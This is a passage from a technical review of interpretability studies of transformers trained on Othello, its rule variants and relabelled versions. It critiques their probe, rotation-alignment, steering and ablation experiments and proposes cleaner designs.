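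The obvious remedy is to change one rule of Othello at a time, but this is difficult because a single change can cut games short. If only the update rule changes, so that trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, every game ends after three or four moves. For example, after E3, D3, C3, F5, two black and two white discs remain. No disc touches one of the other colour, so neither player can trap anything.

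Changing only the legality rule fails for another reason. After Black opens at E3, White's only disc is on D5. White's legal replies in Othello are D3, F3 and F5, but none of them touches D5, so all three are illegal under DelFlank's neighbour rule. The other openings are mirror images or rotations of this one, so a variant that kept Othello's starting board and flips but adopted the neighbour rule would share no prefix longer than one move with Othello. That is less overlap than DelFlank has, even though DelFlank makes all three changes. Designers therefore have to measure overlap for each pair of games, because the number of rules that differ is a poor guide to it.

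Changing only the starting board may not work either. If the discs in the new layout don't touch opposing discs, neither player can outflank anything, so there is no legal first move. These interactions may be why DelFlank makes its changes together, but they don't make the comparison with NoMidFlip easier to interpret.

### Cleaner designs

Researchers can still isolate each rule by comparing pairs of games that don't include Othello. DelFlank could be paired with a game that has the same starting board and neighbour rule but flips trapped discs. Only the update rule would differ, so the starting board and legality rule could not explain the result. Pairing DelFlank with a version that starts from Othello's four central discs would isolate the starting board.

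For legality, a looser version of Othello would work better than a replacement rule. It would allow every normal Othello move plus any move next to a disc of the player's own colour, with the usual flips when a move traps opposing discs. Every Othello prefix would be legal in the looser game until a player had to pass, and the same moves would always produce the same board in both games. A network trained on the pair would need one board and two lists of legal moves. This would be a useful check on the economising argument, because if the probes for the two games still pointed in different directions, conflicting boards could not be the reason.

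Cao and colleagues offer a way to see which rule a mixed network has confused. They divide illegal Othello moves into moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap no opposing pieces, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could distinguish these kinds of violation in the activations of a standard Othello network, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses that information. A network trained on both Othello and its looser version should make moves that trap nothing only while the game could still be the looser one. Moves onto occupied squares would always be errors and would point to a mistake in the network's representation of the board.

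To study overlap itself, researchers need a series of games in which overlap changes gradually while the kind of rule change stays the same. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) uses such a series for networks that learn two tasks in turn, with the second task's rule either identical to the first, shifted by a small angle or shifted by a large one. An Othello series could apply NoMidFlip's update only to trapped lines of at least three, four, five or six discs. A minimum of three gives NoMidFlip itself, and six is the longest line a player can trap. Each increase in the minimum would make conflicts rarer and ambiguous prefixes longer without changing the starting board or the legality rule. To make conflicts more common instead, the series could include a game in which only the disc next to the new one flips, so that even lines of two cause a conflict.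 If the network kept less of the second board as overlap fell along this series, deletion and the neighbour rule could not be responsible.

The series still varies two things together, because games whose boards conflict more often also stay ambiguous for less time. Mixing the games unequally would separate the two. MetaOthello uses evenly weighted mixtures, and *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) notes that earlier work on regression tasks did too. With 99 Othello games for every NoMidFlip game, the rules and the conflicting squares would not change, but after D6, C6, B6, D3, D2 the chance that the game is NoMidFlip would be 1 per cent instead of 50, and the correct probability of D1 would fall from 8.3 to 0.17 per cent. If the network then stopped keeping the NoMidFlip board, low odds would be enough to explain the DelFlank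 result without invoking its unusual rules. If it still kept the board, something else about DelFlank must contribute to the result.

The reverse experiment would raise the odds of DelFlank. Researchers could generate DelFlank games and keep only those whose first 12 moves are also legal in Othello. Because random play almost never produces such games, they could instead build them directly. Either method changes how likely each move is in DelFlank, so they would have to recalculate the correct predictions. If a network still dropped the DelFlank board when the game could plausibly be DelFlank, that would be much stronger evidence than the present result that the network commits to one game.

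With only two games, a network can handle every case using one shared board and a single switch for the squares where the games conflict, so pairs of games can't show how the representation changes as more games are added. Suppose researchers add a third game in which only the disc next to the newly placed one flips. After Black plays D2, D4 is black in Othello and white in both other games, while D5 is white only in the third game. A network with a separate board for each game would need three records of D4, but a network that stores the possible contents of a square would need only two. Editing "white on D4" in the second network would change its predictions for both NoMidFlip and the third game.

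## Changing the tokens while keeping the rules

In a relabelled game, two different lists of tokens lead to the same board, whereas a rule variant can produce different boards from the same list. For example, Othello's opening E3, D3, C5 and its translation into Iago, the relabelled game in MetaOthello, leave the same discs on the same squares and allow the same replies. Since the two games have the same rules, the rules can't explain any difference in how a network represents them.

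### Relabelling one network's games, or half of them

A network starts training with a random vector for each token and no information about what the tokens mean, so exchanging the names of squares throughout the training games leaves the learning problem unchanged. Chawla and colleagues trained some networks only on Othello and others only on Iago. As expected, the two groups had similar average alpha scores, 0.995 on Othello and 0.994 on Iago (both ±0.002).

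Researchers can't tell from these two scores how abstract the board representation is, but they can use the pair of networks to check whether a finding repeats across training runs. Relabelling only changes which random vector each square starts with, so the Iago network amounts to a second training run on Othello, the only repeated run in MetaOthello. If the Othello network has an attention head that tracks corners, researchers can check whether the Iago network has one too.

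A network trained on both labellings is more informative, because it could either use one record of the board for both or learn Othello separately for each.

### One vocabulary, rearranged

Othello and Iago use the same tokens, and most tokens mean one square in Othello and another in Iago. Chawla and colleagues describe the two input vocabularies as disjoint, meaning that they have no tokens in common, but their published files contradict this. In the notes accompanying their training data, they state that Iago assigns squares to tokens by a fixed permutation. Their code for loading the networks sets the vocabulary at 66 tokens, which covers 64 squares, a pass and padding. They give the same size in their notes for every network, including the one trained on both games. Disjoint vocabularies would need 128 tokens for the squares alone.

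Suppose one token means E3 in Othello and B7 in Iago. The network has a single input vector for this token, so it starts processing E3 in Othello and B7 in Iago from the same vector. It starts processing E3 in Iago from a different vector. The two games' directions for E3 will therefore almost inevitably have low similarity in the earliest layers, whatever the network does later.

The network can usually identify the labelling from the first token. Othello has four opening moves, and a random permutation has a 77 per cent chance of giving Iago four entirely different opening tokens. Othello and Iago are therefore easy to tell apart, unlike Othello and NoMidFlip.

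The pass is an anchor token, meaning that it stands for the same move in both vocabularies. There may be others, since a random permutation of the 64 squares leaves one in place on average, but Chawla's group does not report how many.

### Comparing directions after a rotation

Chawla and colleagues compared the mixed network's board probes for Othello and Iago as they had for the rule variants. The average cosine similarity was about 0.03, no higher than for shuffled probes.

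They then rotated one set of directions to fit the other with Procrustes alignment. Let $a_i$ be the 192 Othello directions and $b_i$ the matching Iago directions. The method finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{192} b_i^\top R\,a_i$$

The solution comes from a standard factorisation called the singular value decomposition:

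$$\sum_{i=1}^{192} b_i a_i^\top = U S V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top$$

After alignment at each layer, the average similarity rose to 0.98. For shuffled probes it rose to 0.68.

A rotation can match unrelated vectors this well because it has to preserve only the angles within a set. Take two vectors 90 degrees apart and two others 80 degrees apart. The best rotation leaves each vector 5 degrees from its partner, a similarity of 0.996, even if the two pairs have nothing to do with each other. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, as *SPreV* (2025) explains, so any two random sets have similar internal angles. The small mismatches add up as the sets grow. For $n$ independent random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average similarity after the best rotation is approximately

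$$1 - \frac{n}{4d}$$

With 192 directions in 512 dimensions, this gives 0.91.

The reported baseline of 0.68 is much lower, so the shuffled comparison probably did not use two sets of independent directions. Real board directions are correlated, since a disc that is "mine" can't be "theirs", for example, and correlated sets are harder to match with unrelated ones. The baseline therefore depends on which correlations the shuffle keeps, and Chawla's group says only that the shuffle preserves the distribution. Iago's 0.98 is above both figures. DelFlank's aligned similarity, which is above 0.90 in most layers, is clearly higher only than the 0.68 baseline.

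A stronger shuffle would keep each square's three directions together and change only which squares are paired. For example, E3's Othello directions might be paired with G6's Iago directions, with "mine" still matched to "mine". Researchers would fit a new rotation for each of a thousand such pairings and compare the scores with the true pairing's 0.98. If the directions for different squares were perpendicular, and the angles between the three directions were the same for every square, every pairing would score 1, so the true pairing's high score would not be evidence about the layout of the board. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends a similar calibration for similarity scores in general, after finding that high dimensions and small samples inflate them.

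Othello is unchanged by a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal, so E3 plays the same role as D6, C5 and F4. Three other ways of pairing the squares should therefore fit almost as well as the true one. For example, a rotation of one representation onto the other would probably fit well if it matched each square with its half-turn partner. So a good fit can't establish that the two representations correspond square by square.

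Chawla's group also doesn't compare squares that share a token, such as E3 in Othello and B7 in Iago. If their directions are similar in the later layers, the network represents discs by token rather than by position. That would also produce a similarity near zero between E3 in Othello and E3 in Iago. The group interprets the result after rotation as evidence that the shared structure does not depend on the tokens, but the rotation could be rearranging a representation organised by token. The released probes are enough to check this.

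Chawla's group scored the rotation on the same 192 pairs they had fitted it to. They argue that comparing learned weights requires no separate test data, but the baseline shows how much similarity fitting alone can produce. Holding out some squares would help only partly. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) points out that when there are fewer calibration points than dimensions, the fit determines the rotation only within the space those points span. Directions from 48 squares span at most 144 of the 512 dimensions, so a low score on the other 16 squares could mean only that the fit had not determined how to rotate their directions.

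### Rotating the activations

The next experiment avoids most of these problems because it uses activations. Chawla and colleagues paired the mixed network's activations on Othello games with those on Iago games, and fitted a single rotation to the pairs from all layers and positions. They then gave the network new Othello games. They rotated the residual stream at a chosen layer, let the remaining layers run as usual, and scored the predictions against the correct moves in Iago's tokens.

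Without the rotation, the alpha score was −2.9. With eight legal moves, this score means the correct tokens typically received about 1/3,500 of the probability they should have had. The network assigned high probability to Othello tokens, most of which name the wrong squares in Iago. With the rotation, the score was nearly perfect at every layer except the last.

Testing on new games makes this better evidence than the probe comparison. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) shows how accurate Procrustes alignment can be with enough data. In its synthetic test, the researchers fitted a rotation to 50,000 pairs of 64-dimensional vectors and scored it on unseen pairs. The resulting similarity averaged only 0.004 below the true correlation. A general linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate, overstated the correlation by 0.063, so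 Chawla's group was right to allow only a rotation.

The rotation may do little more than translate the tokens if it is applied early in the network, which then processes an ordinary Iago game. Success in the middle layers is more informative, because the activations there already encode the board and the later layers have to use the rotated version correctly.

At layer 8, the score starts high but falls as the game goes on. Chawla's group suggests that the rotation, which was fitted to all layers together, suits the last layer less well. This is the more convincing part of their explanation, and fitting a rotation to layer 8 alone would test it. They also suggest that a rotation this late can't redirect the earlier computation, which was in Othello's tokens. That shouldn't matter, because both games have the same legal moves on the same board, so renaming the tokens in correct Othello predictions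 would give perfect Iago predictions at any stage.

### Othello in several invented languages

The vocabularies in mOthello really are separate, apart from any anchor tokens the researchers add. Hua and colleagues took random Othello games and translated each into a randomly chosen invented language. They used three types:

| Language type | How it writes a move | E3, D3, C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | one token | e3, d3, c5 |
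| Split | one to three tokens, depending on the move | e3-i, e3-ii, d3-i, c5-i, c5-ii, c5-iii |
| Compositional | one token for the row and one for the column | e, 3, d, 3, c, 5 |

A compositional language renames the moves and also adds information about the board. E3 and D3 share the token "3", which the network can use to infer that they lie on the same line of the board. Two languages match token for token only if both are atomic.

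Hua's group trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on 20 million games, then ran a cross-probe test. They trained a nonlinear probe to read disc colours from layer 6 on games in one language, and applied it unchanged to the other. The table shows its average accuracy over three training runs:

| Language pair | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and atomic | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
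| Atomic and split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Atomic and compositional | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

An accuracy of 0.53 means nothing useful transferred, because guessing from the square and the turn, without any activations, gives about 0.62. With four anchors, transfer is essentially complete, since a probe tested on its own language scored 0.965 in the network where Hua's group compared layers.

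The intermediate figures are harder to interpret because they are averages. The score of 0.82 for atomic pairs with one anchor, for example, could come from two runs at 0.97 and one at 0.53. The anchor may have aligned the languages fully in two runs and not at all in the third, rather than partially in all three. Scores for the individual runs would show which happened.

Hua and colleagues also used the probes to edit the network's record of the board, following the method of the original Othello study. When the languages were not aligned, edits with a probe from the same language left 0.28 errors on average, while edits with a probe from the other language left 2.75. The original study reported 2.68 errors with no edit, so the other language's probe had no useful effect. When the languages were aligned, the two probes left 0.19 and 0.20 errors. This is strong evidence that the network uses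 a single record of the board to choose moves in both languages, because a probe trained on only one language can still change the network's moves in the other.

### What anchors do, and what chance does

Anchors probably help because they force the network to treat some inputs identically. If both languages use the same token for E3, a game that opens there has the same first input in either language, so the activations at that position must match. A full game of Othello normally fills every square, so each anchor appears in nearly every complete game.

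Two languages can also align through a third. Hua's group trained networks on three atomic languages, where the first shared anchors with each of the other two, but those two shared none with each other. A probe transferred between those two with an accuracy of 0.90 when each shared two anchors with the first, and 0.97 when each shared four.

Alignment sometimes happens without anchors. In a network trained on 20 atomic languages, some groups of languages shared a representation, while probes transferred poorly between groups. Among nine networks trained on five languages from different random starts, some formed groups, but none aligned all five languages perfectly. The atomic languages are interchangeable by design, so which ones group together must be due to chance. MetaOthello has one run with Othello and Iago, and the similarity of 0.03 in that run might not recur in another run.

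### The colour-flip correction

When Hua's group applied probes to a split or compositional language, some produced a nearly perfect board with every colour reversed. The group counted these as successes, reasoning that a reversed board carries the same information and that the colour names are arbitrary. They scored each probe both as it stood and with its colours swapped, and kept the higher accuracy.

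This correction is sensible for testing whether the representations match in structure. But without the same colour swap, trying to turn a disc black with a colour-reversed probe would make it white, so the corrected score doesn't quite measure whether one probe works unchanged in both languages.

The likely cause is the choice of labels. Othello networks mainly record discs as "mine" or "theirs", so a colour probe also needs information about whose turn it is. If two languages share the record of ownership but encode the turn in opposite ways, every colour will come out reversed. Probing for "mine" and "theirs" would test this explanation.

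### Alignment without transfer

Researchers who study multilingual models often assume that a shared representation lets training in one language improve performance in another. Hua and colleagues tested this by first training networks on about 460,000 games that all began with the same three moves, which left the networks plenty of room to improve. They then fine-tuned each network on 102,000 games with varied openings, all in one language, and measured how often its top-ranked move was legal in each language.

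Without anchors, the fine-tuning did not help the other language. With eight anchors, the board representations aligned well, but performance in the other language declined. But when networks read two languages and predicted moves in one common output vocabulary, fine-tuning on one atomic input language improved performance in both equally. The benefit to the other language was smaller for split and compositional languages.

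The output layer may explain this result. During fine-tuning in the first language, tokens from the second are never the right answer, so training lowers their scores even if the network's knowledge of the board improves. A common output vocabulary removes this problem. The explanation could be tested by ranking only the second language's tokens before and after fine-tuning. If legal moves ranked first more often afterward, the improved knowledge of the board did transfer and the output layer was hiding it.

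The common vocabulary also directly encourages alignment between the two languages during training, since the same board has to produce the same predictions in both. The success of the common vocabulary therefore doesn't isolate the effect of alignment on transfer. The anchor experiment does show that aligned board representations alone are not enough for transfer.

### Two meanings of a shared representation

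The two studies' measurements agree where they overlap, although their conclusions appear to conflict. Hua's group reports in mOthello that networks trained on separate vocabularies do not reliably share a board representation, while Chawla's group reports in MetaOthello that a network trained on Othello and Iago does. In both studies, directions from one labelling are useless for the other before any rotation, with a probe accuracy of 0.53 in mOthello and a cosine similarity of 0.03 in MetaOthello.

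Hua's group and Chawla's group differ in what they count as a shared representation. Hua's group requires that the same directions encode the board in both languages. Chawla's group requires only that a rotation turns one set of directions into the other, which includes the special case where the directions are already the same and no rotation is needed. The colour-flip correction falls between these two criteria because it permits one specific change.

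Only the stricter meaning implies that the network saves capacity. Suppose a network keeps the Othello board in the first 200 numbers of the residual stream and the Iago board in the next 200, with separate weights for each. The two sets of directions have zero similarity, and a probe for one game cannot decode the board in the other. But swapping the two blocks is a rotation that maps one set of directions exactly onto the other, and the later layers would process the swapped vector as an ordinary Iago position. The network would therefore pass both of the rotation tests that Chawla's group used, even though it has learned Othello twice.

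The group concludes from its whole suite that mixed networks do not divide their capacity into isolated parts. Edits in which one game's probe worked on the other support this for rule variants, but the Iago results are compatible with two separate copies.

The released probes could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could measure how much of the squared length of Iago's directions lies in the space spanned by Othello's. The share would be zero if the two games used separate blocks, and about 37.5 per cent if their directions were unrelated, because Othello's 192 directions span at most that share of the 512 dimensions. A figure near 100 per cent would mean the network reuses the same space in a different arrangement. Even then, the later layers might process the two games with different weights, so researchers would also have to disable the units that matter most for Othello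 and check whether performance on Iago falls as much as performance on Othello.

Adding Iago to the training games lowers the Othello alpha score about as much as adding DelFlank or NoMidFlip does. Iago has no new rules, so one might expect a smaller drop if the network reused Othello's rules for it. The similar drop is only weak evidence that the network learns two copies of the rules, because translating the tokens could also lower the score and the differences are within the confidence intervals. The similar drop also weakens the earlier suggestion that the extra loss in mixed networks comes from learning a second set of rules.

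The training also differed. A two-language mOthello network was trained for nine passes over about 10 million games in each language, while the MetaOthello network was trained for 250 passes over 20 million games in each labelling, which is about 55 times as many presentations. Longer training might align two vocabularies, or it might settle them into separate arrangements. Fitting new probes to the released checkpoints of the Othello–Iago network would test this by showing whether the similarity changes during training.

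### What a relabelled control can support

Iago is most useful as a check on other comparisons. It has exactly Othello's rules, while DelFlank and NoMidFlip do not, yet before any rotation its directions are far less similar to Othello's than theirs are. Raw similarity therefore depends at least partly on whether two games use the same tokens for the same squares, so it can't measure how alike their rules are.

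A relabelled game can also provide a noise level. If a method finds a difference between networks trained separately on Othello and on Iago, the cause must be chance in training or in the method itself. Researchers should attribute a difference between the Othello and NoMidFlip networks to the rules only if it is clearly larger than this. One relabelled network gives only a rough estimate of the noise, but researchers can make as many relabelled games as they like, and each requires only training another network.

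The control can't show how a network handles conflicting rules. Othello and Iago always have the same board once the tokens are translated, so a network can succeed at both without resolving any conflict. A good rotation between Othello and Iago also doesn't make it more likely that Othello and DelFlank share a board.

Both studies split the training games equally among their labellings. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) varied the shares in a similar experiment on natural language, using "cloned languages" that copy a real language exactly but have their own tokens. Training a model on an uneven mixture of Othello and Iago would show whether it reuses the common labelling's representation for the rare one or develops a separate one.

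A single experiment could connect the two studies. Researchers would train networks on two labellings of Othello that either rearrange the same 64 square tokens or use separate tokens, 128 in all. Some networks with separate vocabularies would have no anchors and others would have four, and each design would be repeated with several random seeds. Researchers would then test every network with both the unchanged probe and the best rotation. The networks without anchors matter most, because many of them should fail the unchanged-probe test. If they pass the rotation test as easily as the aligned networks do, a good rotation is not evidence that a network has learned the game only once.

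## Finding where the network decides which rules apply

A network trained on both Othello and NoMidFlip has to determine which rules apply, unlike one trained on two labellings of Othello, which share the same rules. After D6, C6, B6, D3, D2, the disc on D4 is black in Othello and white in NoMidFlip, and White can reply at C4 only in Othello. If White plays C4, the game must be Othello, and from then on the network should give almost no probability to moves that only NoMidFlip allows.

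Chawla and colleagues tried to find the part of the network that determines which game's rules apply. They used probes to read the game's identity from the activations, steered the activations towards one game or the other, and removed components to see what went wrong. These experiments support different claims. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations. Removing a component tests whether the network needs it, and steering tests whether changing the activations is enough to change the predictions. An effect should also be specific, so a comparable change elsewhere in the network should not produce it.

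### Reading the game's identity

At each layer, researchers trained a linear probe to predict the probability that each game was being played, as calculated exactly with Bayes' rule from the moves so far. As a baseline, they trained another probe on the move list, coded as 3,600 zeros and ones, one for each of 60 possible moves at each of 60 points in the game. The probes on layers 1 to 4 did no better than this baseline. From layer 5 onwards, the probes were about 90 per cent accurate, meaning here that their probabilities were off by about 0.1 on average.

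This measure makes it easy to score well on ambiguous prefixes. A probe that always answered "one half" would score 100 per cent wherever both games are equally likely, and 50 per cent wherever only one is possible. The baseline has the same advantage, so this can't explain the gain at layer 5. But a linear baseline is easy to beat, because whether a move rules out a game depends on the board, and therefore on combinations of earlier moves, which a linear probe on the move list can't work out. A nonlinear classifier given simple summaries of the moves, like the floors for board probes, would be a harder test.

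Chawla and colleagues also extended ambiguous prefixes with a move that is legal only in Othello, which should reduce the probability of NoMidFlip to zero. The probes on layers 5 and 6 showed this drop most reliably, although they responded less in longer games.

### Steering at one layer

To test whether the network uses this information, they subtracted the probe's direction for Othello from its direction for NoMidFlip and added the result to the residual stream on ambiguous prefixes, one layer at a time. This clearly favoured moves that fit NoMidFlip at layer 5, but had little effect at layers 1 to 4 and 6 to 8.

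In the last three layers, probes can still read the game's identity, but editing it no longer changes the moves. Brodjian and colleagues found a similar boundary for the board in standard Othello, where a single edit along a linear probe's directions worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards. They infer that the network has assembled the board by the middle layers and then calculates the legal moves without returning to the move history. If that is right, information about which game is in progress has to arrive before this calculation gets far.

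Steering at layer 5 hardly changed what the NoMidFlip board probe read in later layers, even on conflicting squares. In the example, the probe would read D4 as white with or without steering, but steering would raise the probability of D1, which is legal only if D4 is white. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network keeps both boards and that steering changes how much weight each one gets.

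### Removing components

To find out which attention heads and MLPs produce the signal, the researchers tracked the game probe's margin, which is its score for the right game minus its score for the wrong one. The first three layers supplied only about 19 per cent of the margin present after layer 4. The layer-4 MLP raised the margin about fivefold, and the layer-5 attention heads then added the largest increase.

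They also set the output of each component at the latest move to zero and measured the change in the margin at layer 5:

| Component removed | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| Layer-4 MLP | −3.97 |
| All attention heads in layer 5 | −1.58 |
| Head 5 in layer 5 | −1.77 |
| Next most important head in layer 5 | −0.17 |
| Layer-5 MLP | −1.16 |

They conclude that the layer-4 MLP writes most of the signal and that head 5 passes it to the layer-5 MLP in a form that later layers can use.

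The removals show that these components matter, but not that they form a path. Removing head 5 alone hurts performance more than removing all eight heads, so either some of the other heads counteract it or the layer-5 MLP responds differently to the two changes. The measured effect of removing the layer-4 MLP also includes the disruption this causes in layer 5, as Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. Path patching would test the path by replacing the layer-4 MLP's output with its output on another prefix, but only in the input to head 5. If head 5 mainly passes on the MLP's signal, this should hurt performance nearly as much as removing the head.

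Head 5 was the most important in all 1,000 random resamples of the prefixes, so its top rank in this network is unlikely to depend on the choice of prefixes.

### Does the layer-4 MLP mark the conflicts?

Chawla and colleagues also conclude that the layer-4 MLP writes a "rule-conflict feature" on exactly the squares where the games disagree. They used prefixes that are legal in only one game. For each square, they took the direction that separates its true contents from its contents in the other game, and measured how far the MLP's output pointed that way. The average was 2.16 on conflicting squares and about zero on the rest. Squares that conflict more often also had higher averages, with a correlation of 0.975.

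The contrast may come from the method. On squares where the games agree, the contents are the same in both, so no direction separates them. If the researchers computed the direction by subtracting one probe direction from the other, it is zero on those squares, and so is the score, whatever the MLP writes. Squares that rarely conflict would then have low averages because most of their values are zero. The reported rank-biserial correlation, which compares how the two groups of squares rank, fits this explanation. It is 0.82, the value that would result if every agreeing square scored exactly zero, 91 per cent of the conflicting ones scored above zero and the other 9 per cent scored below.

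The average of 2.16 still suggests that the MLP pushes conflicting squares towards their true contents. To show that it does not affect other discs, the researchers would need a direction that exists on every square, such as the one from "theirs" to "mine".

### Steering on unseen prefixes

The main causal test used prefixes that could still come from either game. Chawla and colleagues learned a direction for each of the three components from one set of ambiguous prefixes and steered the network on a separate set. They then looked at the probability on moves that are legal in exactly one game and calculated Othello's share of it:

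| Steering | Othello's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| Whole circuit, towards Othello | 0.68 |
| Whole circuit, towards NoMidFlip | 0.01 |
| Runner-up head in layer 5 | unchanged |

Steering head 5 alone had a weaker effect than steering the whole circuit.

Steering towards NoMidFlip almost eliminated the moves that only Othello allows, dividing Othello's odds by about 90. Steering towards Othello multiplied those odds by only about 2.3, and NoMidFlip's moves kept nearly a third of the share. The circuit is therefore nearly sufficient for selecting NoMidFlip, but the evidence shows only a partial influence on selecting Othello.

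The strength of the edit could explain some of this. The effect grew steadily with strength, so a stronger edit might have raised the share well above 0.68. Or another part of the network may help to rule out NoMidFlip, in which case even a strong edit to these three components would leave some of NoMidFlip's moves in place. Plotting the share against edit strength in both directions would help to separate these explanations.

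The share can also mislead because it leaves out all other moves. After D2, the correct prediction gives C4 12.5 per cent and the three moves legal only in NoMidFlip a total of 25 per cent. Suppose steering cut C4 to 0.25 per cent and did not change those three. Othello's share would fall to 0.01, although the network would be no more likely to play those three moves. A real switch to NoMidFlip would double their total to 50 per cent.

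Chawla and colleagues treat a share of 0.5 as no preference between the games. But in this example the correct share is one third, even though the games are equally likely, because NoMidFlip has more moves of its own. Whether the unsteered 0.48 is right depends on the exact mixture for the prefixes they tested.

The runner-up head is a useful control because it sits in the same layer and its direction was learned in the same way. But it is a fair comparison only for head 5 alone, not for the full circuit, which also includes two MLPs. No comparable test steered a different MLP.

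### What goes wrong without the circuit

When the researchers removed the circuit, the probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964. The probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115, more than a hundredfold. Chawla and colleagues argue that the circuit matters on the few inputs where the network has to tell the games apart, and that an overall legality score hides this.

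Removing the circuit also does other damage. Illegal moves now receive 3.6 per cent of the probability, and wrong-game moves account for 1.15 points of that. At least 2.45 points, about two-thirds of the total, go to moves that neither game allows. The layer-4 MLP probably has other functions, such as updating the board, that are lost with it. Removing an MLP from another layer would show how much of the wrong-game probability comes from general damage.

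The figure of 1.15 per cent also needs a baseline. Researchers could calculate how much probability a network that always gave both games equal weight would assign to the wrong game's moves on these prefixes. If this baseline is close to 1 per cent, removing the circuit destroys nearly all information about which game is in progress. If it is 10 per cent, the network still distinguishes the games fairly well without the circuit, so the circuit is helpful but not necessary.

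### An earlier decision for DelFlank

In the network trained on Othello and DelFlank, steering worked at different layers. Early in the game, on prefixes legal in both games, steering towards DelFlank at layers 2 and 3 achieved about 75 per cent of the maximum possible improvement in the alpha score for DelFlank's moves. This fell to about 30 per cent by move 30. Steering at layer 5 had essentially no effect.

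Early steering also changed the board readout. The DelFlank probe's accuracy at layer 5 rose from 67.1 per cent to 77.4 per cent after steering at layer 2, and to 75.8 per cent after steering at layer 3. Chawla and colleagues infer that the network handles conflicting rules in two ways: if both games remain plausible, it keeps both boards and weighs them in the middle layers, but if one game is very unlikely, it selects the other early and drops the unlikely game's board.

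A simpler possible explanation is that steering works at different layers because the evidence for which game is being played becomes available at different layers, rather than because of how plausible the two games are. The tokens alone often reveal a DelFlank game, for instance when one of them repeats. Telling NoMidFlip from Othello requires working out which discs have flipped, so the network can't do it until it has computed much of the board. Researchers could test this explanation by starting each Othello and NoMidFlip game with a token that names the game. If steering then worked in the early layers, the availability of evidence would be enough to explain the difference.

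The improved board reading is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at layer 2 is still part of the sum at layer 5, where it shifts the probe's scores by the same amount on every prefix. If the shift favours "empty", accuracy could rise without the network recovering any of the DelFlank board. Adding the layer-2 vector directly at layer 5 and reading the probe there would measure this effect. If the network has switched boards, the Othello probe should also become less accurate.

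### Activations that the network never produces

Steering relies on the assumption that the edited network still works in its usual way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this assumption fails. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius $r$. One lies at the right-hand edge and another at the top. An edit that combines the horizontal position of one with the vertical position of the other produces a point at a distance of

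$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = 1.41\,r$$

from the centre, well outside the circle, although both of its coordinates are natural. They also measured such departures in language models under several common kinds of intervention, including adding the difference between two averages.

A departure from ordinary activations is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. It is a problem for claims about the normal mechanism if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant, because the edit can then produce the expected answer in a way the unedited network never does. Steering an ambiguous prefix carries this risk. Strong steering makes the activations indicate that the game is certainly NoMidFlip even though the moves so far don't settle which game it is, and no ordinary game produces that combination.

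Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways, built to stay inactive on every test prompt, to four language models and ran about 1.4 million interventions. Because they could switch the pathways off, they knew which successes depended on them. Measuring the distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbours did not help identify these false successes, and on a task about gendered pronouns it did worse than chance.

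Their own test holds the later MLP neurons within the ranges they show in ordinary runs with the same output, and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

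In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges, so the problem may be rare. But for one task in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 per cent when Liu and Chen searched for successful interventions while excluding the directions that normally carry the answer. Researchers could run the same test on MetaOthello. They would record each later neuron's range on prefixes that can only be NoMidFlip, apply the steering while keeping the neurons within those ranges, and see whether Othello's share still falls to 0.01.

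### A chess edit that may only suppress a move

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on 94 million chess games from Lichess and edited its record of the board. In each test, they found the square that the network ranked first as its next token, usually the starting square of its preferred move, and subtracted the probe direction for the piece on that square. They then measured how much probability fell on legal moves once that piece was gone. The average over nearly 500,000 interventions of all kinds gives a useful set of comparisons:

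| Edit | Board used for scoring | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0.997 |
| None | piece removed | 0.410 |
| Linear probe | piece removed | 0.888 |
| Activations from six tokens later | original | 0.550 |
| Activations from six tokens later | later board | 0.620 |

A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, while the probe edit left it unchanged 0.05 per cent of the time. The effect therefore depends on the edit's direction, not just its size. Edits based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, scored about 41 per cent, hardly better than making no edit.

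The score of 0.888 doesn't show that the network now computes moves for a board without the piece. If an edit only prevented the network from choosing the piece's square and left the other probabilities in proportion, about 0.41 of the probability would remain on legal moves and 0.003 on illegal ones. Suppressing that one token would therefore give a legal share of about 99 per cent, which is higher than the probe edit's score. A better test would use edits that make new moves legal, such as removing a piece that blocks a rook. The Othello experiments already do this, because their flips can add legal moves as well as remove them, and the error count includes both.

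The poor result with activations from later in the game is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Davis and colleagues added the later vector to the current one instead of replacing it, so the network received a blend of two positions, which may not be a natural activation even though both vectors are.

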